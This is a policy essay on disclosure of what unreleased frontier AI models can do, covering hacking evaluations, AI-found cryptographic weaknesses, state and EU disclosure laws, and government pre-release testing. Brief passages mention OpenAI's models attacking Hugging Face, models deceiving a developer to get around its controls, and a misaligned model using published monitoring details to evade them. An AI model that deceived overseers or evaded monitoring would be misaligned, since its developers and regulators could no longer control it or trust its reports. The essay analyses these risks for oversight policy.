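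Other companies' models were improving too. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though the institute couldn't yet tell whether this was a lasting change or a one-time jump. By December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

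In April, nobody had shown that Mythos could defeat a well-defended target, as the sceptics said, but those who thought Anthropic had mostly made up the danger were wrong. The debate moved forward without a public release, but only because Anthropic let a competent outsider test the model twice. If it had refused, people would probably have gone on arguing about its motives.

### Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

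Anthropic's customers eventually got a related model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) describes it and Claude Mythos 5 as two forms of one new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic published a system card for both and corrected some of its details on 25 June.

The US government used export controls to hold up Fable, as the AI Futures Project's post on delayed deployment noted. This was presumably possible because export controls limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, and foreigners can sign up for a model that is open to everyone. In late June, OpenAI also restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol because of officials' security concerns.

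Once Fable reached customers, they could learn a good deal about how a model of this strength writes, plans and programs, but they learned very little about its hacking, the ability that had brought bankers to meetings with the Treasury. The AI Security Institute was still the best public source on that ability, so release did not replace the announcement and the outside test.

The delays to Fable and GPT-5.6 at least became public. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people know and occasionally slows them. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that it is not entirely clear why it keeps this quiet. He likes the result and calls it smart, proactive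 thinking. He may be right, but voters can't judge whether officials were wise to stop a model without knowing which model it was or what it could do.

### Proofs that anyone can check

A company can also show what an unreleased model can do by publishing the model's work. This works especially well for mathematics, because people can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with code for Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof; human mathematicians had to read the rest.

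Publishing only successes can give a misleading impression of a model. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open research problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or advanced roughly 9% of them, which is astonishing, but somebody who saw only the 722 manuscripts might think it could solve almost anything.

The Riemann hypothesis was a much harder single problem. This 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed was probably the most famous open question in mathematics for most of the time since. On 20 November Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The Lean community certified it the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein later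 confirmed both the original and a shorter version of 76,000 lines with his own computer checks.

People could confirm that the proof was correct without trusting Anthropic, but they have to trust Anthropic and Alpöge about how the work was divided. Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof doesn't show how much that guidance mattered, how many attempts failed or how much computing power the work used. A legislator would want these facts because they determine whether such results will soon be routine or remain rare collaborations between a model and an outstanding mathematician.

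Published results have one advantage over release. Few customers push a model to its limit, but a company that spends heavily on a hard problem and publishes the answer shows everyone something close to the model's full ability, and can do so months before the model is on sale.

A proof produced by an unreleased model is evidence about its mathematical reasoning, and perhaps about its research ability more generally, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model would deceive its users or help somebody make a pathogen. While most voters can understand that a machine solved a famous problem, few can work out what that implies for their jobs or for the law.

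### The cryptography statement

Skill at mathematics also matters for encryption, which protects data by relying on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly. In the summer of 2026, VandeHei reports, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on this mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November.

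The public heard about it from the government on 2 December, when the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. On the same day, the NSA and two other US government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes messages so mixed that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

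Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the American post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, and said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

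Experts tried to work out what had not been made public. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and told people to assume that RSA, the other main method, was affected too. The Financial Times, as relayed by Bloomingbit, reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Rob Joyce, who used to work at the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

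People with money at stake acted before experts agreed. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and Tsai quotes a report that four bitcoin wallets, inactive since the currency's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses within hours of the government's warning.

In the same week, on 30 November, Anthropic published research on a theoretical attack against lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that outside cryptographers examined the work and judged it interesting but no threat to encryption in use. The attack had sounded alarming, but specialists could read the research and found within days that it was manageable. They could not read the private findings, so they could not reassure people or tell them to hurry. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

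There is a decent case for keeping such attacks secret. Publishing an attack on encryption would help criminals and foreign intelligence services before most organisations could replace their systems, which can take years. Even naming the affected algorithm would show rivals where to direct their own models. Releasing the model without restrictions would have been worse, since customers could have looked for such weaknesses themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop both their commercial and internal models from developing new attacks of this kind.

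The other side also has strong arguments. The two companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian doubts that the United States can keep a monopoly on mathematics. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST, the civilian standards agency, speak for it instead of the NSA. The NSA is poorly suited to that role because its job includes breaking other people's codes, and outsiders can't tell whether it already knew about these weaknesses.

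Altman, whose 2023 essay argued that people should have time to experience AI for themselves, sided with the government here. According to Geo News, he said on a podcast that encryption was something of a special case and that the government should decide "who sees what when." The exception may grow, as the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and let the agency see any significant findings first.

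### When an announcement only asks for trust

Specific claims are useful even before anyone checks them, because a company can be caught making a false one. If the OpenBSD bug had not existed, OpenBSD's maintainers would have said so within the day. Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of unnamed flaws carried no such risk until the company published a ledger whose entries VulnCheck could count. The cryptography statement is more like the claim about thousands of flaws, because outsiders may not find out for years if it is overstated.

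Independent confirmation helps only as far as the person giving it is free to speak. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the cryptographic discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and his agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. His statement makes it much less likely that the companies invented the problem, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which systems to replace first. The AI Security Institute's page on Mythos was more useful because it explained how the tests worked and where they fell short.

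A company that can't give details can also make its claim more credible through its actions. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Moving that fast is expensive and disruptive, so companies would be unlikely to do it for publicity. Outsiders can also check at least part of the change, since anyone can see which encryption a public website uses.

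The companies could have gone further without revealing their findings. Zero-knowledge proofs can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. A company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its sealed findings on the day it makes them. The fingerprint would not reveal the findings, but once the company published them, everyone could confirm what it had known and when. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their discovery dates secret, perhaps because even a date would help an adversary, but a fingerprint of a document with an uninformative title would reveal little.

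None of these methods informs the public about a discovery that a company doesn't disclose. Anthropic chose to announce Mythos, and OpenAI chose to post its manuscripts. The cryptographic work became public when the NSA decided to warn people. By then at least three companies and two government agencies had known about it since the summer, while voters had heard only rumours.

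## Rules that make companies disclose what their models can do

Lawmakers can require disclosure instead of leaving the decision to companies. The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, California's law on frontier models has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add federal duties.

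These rules require companies to disclose a fair amount about the models they release. They require much less about unreleased models, and nearly all of that goes to officials in confidence.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes duties on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

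SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The ability to do most of an accountant's work is not a catastrophic risk in this sense, so a company can comply without mentioning it.

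A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of its risk assessments. A system card can serve as this report.

SB 53 treats a model as deployed once its developer makes it available to any third party for use, unless that access is mainly for development or testing. Limited access therefore counts. On a plain reading, Anthropic had to publish a report on Mythos once Project Glasswing's partners could use it, even though the model wasn't on general sale. Anthropic would not have had to publish one if it had kept Mythos for its own staff.

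Every three months, a large developer must give California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally. It can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The requirement covers only assessments the developer has made, and its own framework largely determines which ones it makes.

Very few people will read the internal-use summaries. The office must limit them to staff with a specific need to know, and journalists can't get them under the state's public records law. SB 53 lets officials forward incident reports and employees' complaints to the legislature, but it has no such provision for these summaries, so legislators have no clear right to read them.

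An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required companies to publicly disclose their risk assessments of internal models. Lawmakers removed that requirement in response to opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September. They also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

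Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if they harm someone. A loss of control, for example, has to cause death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 probably didn't qualify. It might have if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

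A company may black out trade secrets in the documents it publishes, along with anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

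### New York's RAISE Act

Lawmakers replaced much of the text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with language like California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). No company has had to file anything under it yet.

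The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same thresholds, public framework, reports on deployed models and permitted redactions as California's law. It also requires the same confidential quarterly summary on internal use, which goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The differences mostly give officials more power. A company needs the office's agreement to use a different reporting schedule, and must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The office may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies and write new reporting or publication rules without further legislation.

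Large developers must also file a statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement identifies the company, its offices and its main owners, but not its models. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

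When a signatory to the Code puts one of the most powerful models on the European market, it must give the AI Office, a branch of the European Commission, a detailed Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, the report covers how the company has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Of the rules now in force, this one comes closest to making a company disclose how it uses its own model. The company must update the report when the model's abilities change materially. It must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, even if they involve a model it never released.

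It is much less clear whether a company owes a Model Report on a model it only uses internally. Kwon and Casper give a fairly good argument that it could. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Under one of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, a model counts as placed on the market once its maker builds it into such a system. Most models that staff use with tools would qualify. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think this covers using AI to speed up commercial model development.

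Yet they also conclude that, for internal models, European regulators mostly receive the company's general safety framework, because a company owes the detailed reports only when it places a model on the market. That fits awkwardly with their reading of the recital, under which a company should owe the detailed report for internal models too. Companies have good reason to prefer the narrower reading, and a company whose staff use the model only in San Francisco could also argue that nobody has put it into service in the EU.

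The public sees little of these documents either way. The Code calls for companies to publish summaries only as far as this helps to manage the largest risks, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. The penalties are far heavier than California's, since the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, this power began in August 2026.

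### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned one part of their long June draft into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. They introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees the same day. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

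The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. A large developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. A very large one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

Large developers would publish a framework and a report on each model they deploy, much as in California, and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they follow the framework. Every three months they would send a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would have 72 hours to report an incident. Here a loss of control would count as an incident even if it injured nobody, so the Hugging Face attack would have had a much better chance of qualifying.

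Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. Its staff could see the company's unredacted records and systems and talk to its personnel. At least every six months, the organisation would report to the company and the government at the same time on whether the company was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, including risk from internal use. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. If an official thought the redactions went too far, the Under Secretary would review them. Neither state law gives the public a regular outside assessment like this.

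The penalties are also more serious. Each day of a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, so a report filed 90 days late could cost a company $90 million. If the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, an emergency order could suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its sale.

The bill's public disclosure rule is weaker for models with limited access. If a company, for security reasons, gives a model only to partners under a confidentiality agreement, it could postpone the public report as long as it sent a copy to the Under Secretary. Anthropic might have been able to delay its system card for Mythos this way.

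The outside assessments would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would have a year after the first licence to hire an assessor. Together, these steps could easily take 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then.

In a press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promises one national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, states could no longer create new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The effect on existing laws matters more. DLA Piper judged in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the June draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. Voters would lose little information about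 internal use if federal rules replaced SB 53 and RAISE, since both states keep developers' summaries of it confidential.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Licensing matters for disclosure because readers have less reason to trust an evaluator's report if the company can choose any evaluator it likes.

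### A model that nobody outside ever uses

Suppose a Californian company with offices in New York and Dublin earns $10 billion a year and spends heavily on AI. On 1 February 2027 it finishes a model much stronger than anything on sale. Its researchers use the model for nine months, mostly to write code and run experiments for the next one, and nothing goes badly wrong. On 1 November the company retires the model without having sold it or lent it to a partner. Suppose also that Congress passed the FRONTIER Act long before 2027 and that all of it is in force, which gives the act its best chance.

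| Rule | What officials would receive | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries around the end of March, June, September and December | The company's general framework |
| RAISE | The same summaries, which the New York office may share with other agencies | The same framework, and the company's name on a register |
| EU Code | The safety framework, and a Model Report only if internal use counts as placing on the market | Probably nothing about this model |
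| FRONTIER Act | Quarterly risk summaries, and an outside assessor's report by the end of July | A redacted copy of the assessor's report by the end of August |

The Office of Emergency Services would receive its first summary about two months after staff began using the model. The summary wouldn't have to include the model's name, any test scores or how much of the company's research the model was doing. If the company judged the risk to be low, a paragraph explaining why might be enough.

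New York's legislators might eventually learn about the model from a yearly report. Starting in January 2028, the state's office must send this report to the governor and legislative leaders, and it may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could choose not to mention the model, which the company would have retired by then.

The FRONTIER Act's row shows the latest possible dates, which would apply if the assessor's previous report came out just before the model was ready. The public would then get the next report when the model was seven months old. Readers would learn whether the outside assessor thought the company's safeguards were adequate, but the assessor wouldn't have to state publicly that this model existed or what it could do.

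Only the Californian and European rules applied in 2026. If a company did all this between March and November, Californian officials now have perhaps three confidential summaries, and voters know about it only if the company or one of its employees told them.

Companies can promise more than the law requires. As Charnock and colleagues note, Anthropic's safety policy commits it to cover internal models in its risk reports if they may pose risks beyond those of its public models. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" from a risk report. If a company writes such a promise into its SB 53 framework, breaking it becomes a violation that the Attorney General can pursue. But the company can later remove the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

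A company that never sells anything could have to disclose even less. SB 53 and RAISE require internal-use summaries only from developers with over $500 million in revenue, and money from investors isn't revenue. A laboratory that raised $20 billion and worked privately towards one very powerful model would not have to send either state a summary. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, with a lower threshold of $50 million over three years, which the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. Developers with no public model, whose internal models are furthest ahead of what the public can use, might therefore have the lightest duties.

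### Rules written for products

Kwon and Casper trace the weak treatment of internal models to assumptions that lawmakers inherited from product regulation. These assumptions are that a firm develops a product before selling it, that the danger comes from customers using it, and that the firm's duties begin when the product enters the market. An AI model that helps build its successor breaks all of these assumptions because it does important work while its maker is still developing it.

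The rules don't make clear which internal uses they cover. SB 53 and RAISE both require a company's framework to explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would forbid companies to deploy a model that fails its requirements, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not cover purely internal use. AI used to build AI is the hardest case for all these definitions, and Americans for Responsible Innovation published a proposal on it in October 2026.

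Internal models also change between reports. A company selling a model has some reason to keep each version stable, since customers build on it, but staff can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools and split it into several variants. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single change was big enough to require an update, and the company decides what counts as big enough. At the pace METR has recently measured, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 in the three months between summaries.

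The hardest gap to close is that officials can't ask about a model they have never heard of. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a company's code, training data and model weights, but officials would have to know which company to ask. A company could run a very capable internal system for years in breach of the bill, and nobody outside the company would know unless an employee spoke up or the company released it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies must submit their plans to regulators before testing a drug on people.

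Regulators could require a company to report based on what its model does, such as carrying out work the company relies on or operating with reduced safeguards. Or they could require a report once the total computing power used to run the model passes a set limit. The first rule covers the activities that matter, but officials would depend on the company's own description of its work. The computing limit is easier to check and harder to evade, but a company might exceed it on harmless tasks and stay below it on dangerous ones.

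Kwon and Casper published their analysis in January 2026, before Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which would close some of these gaps. The bill refers to internal use without the word "extensively", requires large developers to register, and sends licensed assessors into the very large ones. An assessor who learned that a model had changed enough to invalidate an earlier finding would have to tell the Under Secretary within seven days. The bill still does not require companies to list their frontier models, the simplest thing officials would need to know.

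### What fuller disclosure would contain

SB 53, RAISE and the Code leave open what a company should write about its internal models. Charnock and colleagues propose questions for companies to answer about these models' capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for work such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. For each question, they suggest publishing a high-level account and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

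Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose how their internal models relate to their public ones and how far the models' abilities differ, including any sudden jump in hacking ability. They would also ask for scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering, and for the share of the company's internal computing that goes to internal models. The public could see the scores and a general comparison, but only officials would see the exact computing figures. Officials would also be told which family a model belongs to, and the public would learn this after a short delay. The scores may not help for long, since Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest models may be close to the top of both tests.

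On usage, a company would say what tasks its models do and whether they typically work for seconds, hours or days without human direction. It would also report what share of changes to its training code a human expert reviews. A public version might mention only coding help or data generation, while details of the models' autonomy went to trusted outsiders. This is the least satisfying part of the proposal for voters, who can guess that an AI company uses AI to write code but not how long the AI works alone or whether anybody checks its work.

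Safety mitigations include monitoring, limits on what a model can do without approval, and testing the monitors by trying to fool them. A company would also report how its models score on tests for misalignment. Charnock and colleagues distinguish methods of shaping a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe in public, from the specific systems that catch violations, whose details could help someone evade them.

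Governance covers forbidden uses, rules for staff, responses to worrying behaviour and how many employees can use the model. The number of employees with access is relevant to the fear that a few insiders could gain too much power. The public would again get an outline, and regulators would get the details of who has access and what auditors found.

If a company will answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise how internal models differ from public ones, what mitigations are in place, which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and how much of its training code people review. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly, and they prefer a separate report to a section in a system card. Only a separate report would cover the nine-month model, because a company doesn't publish a system card for a model it never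 releases.

### Objections to disclosure

Detailed reports could give away trade secrets. Competitors might infer a new training run, long before any release, from a sudden rise in the computing power devoted to internal models. Charnock and colleagues propose delays, rounded figures and confidentiality agreements. These should satisfy a company that is willing to tell regulators, but each also keeps information from voters. Companies overstate the objection, since they disclose similar information when it suits them. OpenAI published how many agent-workdays it uses for every human workday, and Anthropic publicised a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood's complaint about Anthropic's figure shows why rules should require companies to disclose their methods along with their numbers.

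Disclosure could also speed up the race between companies. If one laboratory reports that AI now does most of its research, its rivals may feel they have to catch up. Because of this risk, Charnock and colleagues keep the figures most likely to provoke rivals, such as computing budgets, in private reports. The AI Futures Project argues that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. This argument is probably stronger for a quarterly filing than for a product launch, which also brings in customers and investors. A filing would speed up the race somewhat, but very likely less than releasing the same model would.

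A filing that describes precisely how a company monitors its models could help a thief, a disloyal employee or even a misaligned model that read it. This is a good reason to keep those details confidential, but not much of a reason to hide how capable a model is. Disclosing a very strong internal model might attract spies, but those who could steal it are probably watching the leading companies already.

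The most damaging objection is that companies would be assessing their own models. California and New York ask for summaries, and Kwon and Casper point out that neither state has a way to check them against the underlying test results. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a report creates a written record that can be used against them later. SB 53 supports this argument by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

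This reply works against outright lies, but a company can also mislead by choosing what to measure, and its written record will still look fine. It may also avoid finding out what its models can do. Charnock and colleagues concede that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely, and a law that requires a summary of "any assessment" makes this easier. The obvious remedy is outside checks, either by the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors or by evaluators whom companies let in voluntarily.

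Regulators can act on a confidential report if a competent outsider has verified it, but even a verified report doesn't help voters unless at least part of it is public.

### What a voter could get from a filing

Under current rules, a voter learns more about AI from an hour with a released model than she can learn about an unreleased one through SB 53. She can't read the summaries the law requires, and they cover mass-casualty risks, while she may mainly want to know whether AI will take her job.

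The public could learn much more if companies had to publish a page every three months on what their best internal model can do and how they use it. A company might disclose that this model completes month-long programming projects that its public model fails, that the model often works for two days without human direction, and that people review a fifth of the changes it makes to the company's training code. Voters could understand all of this, and they couldn't learn it by using the company's public chatbot.

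Readers of a filing would still miss some of what people learn by using a model, such as how to discount an impressive claim after catching the model in a confident mistake. They may suspect hype, as many did when Anthropic announced Mythos, or believe too much, like people who take a long time horizon to mean that AI can replace an engineer. An outside assessor's signature would help with the suspicion. To avoid believing too much, people need some experience with a model of roughly similar strength, so filings work best when companies also release models not much weaker than the ones they describe.

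Filings might also fail to make people care. The court brief with invented cases spread because it was a good story about something people could try for themselves, and a quarterly statement about reviewed code is not. But most voters wouldn't need to read the statement, because reporters would. Americans' worry about AI rose fastest before most of them had tried ChatGPT, which suggests that people can care about AI without having used it.

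## Government testing before release

Officials who test a model can judge it for themselves instead of relying on the company's account in a quarterly filing. In 2026, American and British testers examined several of the strongest models in the world, including some that no customer could use.

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark made an early case for this kind of work in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), around the time Clark helped to found Anthropic. They thought traditional lawmaking was too slow for AI. They argued that governments should pay for the staff and tools to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, so that officials notice dangerous abilities early. Their proposal was mainly about informing policymakers. Voters learn from a test only if the testers publish the results, and American and British officials have made opposite choices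 about publishing.

### How a test works

CAISI, the American office that tests AI models, began as the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order. The Trump administration renamed it, and observers expected its focus to shift from safety to speeding up AI development. But it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

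No federal law requires companies to give the government access to their models, so testing starts with an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five. Meta, which also builds advanced models, was not among the five.

The company then gives CAISI access to the model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can therefore check answers that a released model would refuse to give. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This gives government testers an advantage over METR and the companies themselves, because some questions about weapons or codebreaking are useful only to an examiner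 who knows the answer, which may be secret.

The findings go back to the company, which can use them to improve the model. They also go to other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that CAISI convenes. NIST said the agreements would support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of AI within government, but it did not mention the public's understanding.

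By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. That is a lot for a small office. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At list prices, OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost roughly three times CAISI's annual budget. Companies may let the government use their models cheaply, but testers with so little money probably can't discover everything a model can do when its owner spends heavily on it.

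### The June executive order

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April made the White House more interested in seeing models early. By the start of May, the administration was reportedly considering some form of government clearance for new models. A draft executive order leaked later that month, and the White House had already invited AI executives to a signing when Trump abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said the order could have hurt American competitiveness.

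Trump signed a new version of the order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called it nearly identical to the leaked draft, but it gives the government up to 30 days with a model instead of up to 90. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some in the industry had wanted 14. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits the shorter period to David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, who also kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory.

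The text, which the government published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with several steps:

1. Security agencies develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A company developing a model may ask the government whether it qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
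3. The company may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The company and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days are counted back from limited access, not from public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to chosen partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November. Officials could start testing on 1 September, two months before the public gets it. Thirty days should be enough for a standard test like METR's.

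Anthropic's staff began using Mythos widely on 24 February, and its partners got it on 7 April. A 30-day preview would have started on 8 March, 12 days after widespread internal use began. A 90-day preview would have had to start on 7 January, before most of Anthropic had the model, so Anthropic would have had to give officials access during training or delay the launch until late May. Dean Ball has pointed out that companies earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months of sales, which helps explain why they disliked the draft.

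The order defines covered models by hacking benchmarks, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not qualify. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements, but the order does not name CAISI. It only requires consulting Commerce, CAISI's parent department, and BGR notes that the May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation.

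Companies formally remain in charge of releases, but events soon cast doubt on their control in practice. The order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* told the law firm's clients that the government had no veto and that developers would still decide when to release. Later that month, however, the government was approving the partners who could use GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to VandeHei, the administration has since rejected or pulled back several models. A company that wants government contracts, export permission and the president's goodwill may not feel free to ignore a voluntary request.

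### Models that never get near a launch

The order's preview is timed from a planned release date. A company that plans to keep a model for its own staff has no such date, so the nine-month model in the earlier example would never reach the testers under the order. The company could still volunteer the model, but officials would depend on it to do so. Some companies have told officials about internal work, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which privately told the NSA and CAISI about their cryptographic progress in the summer.

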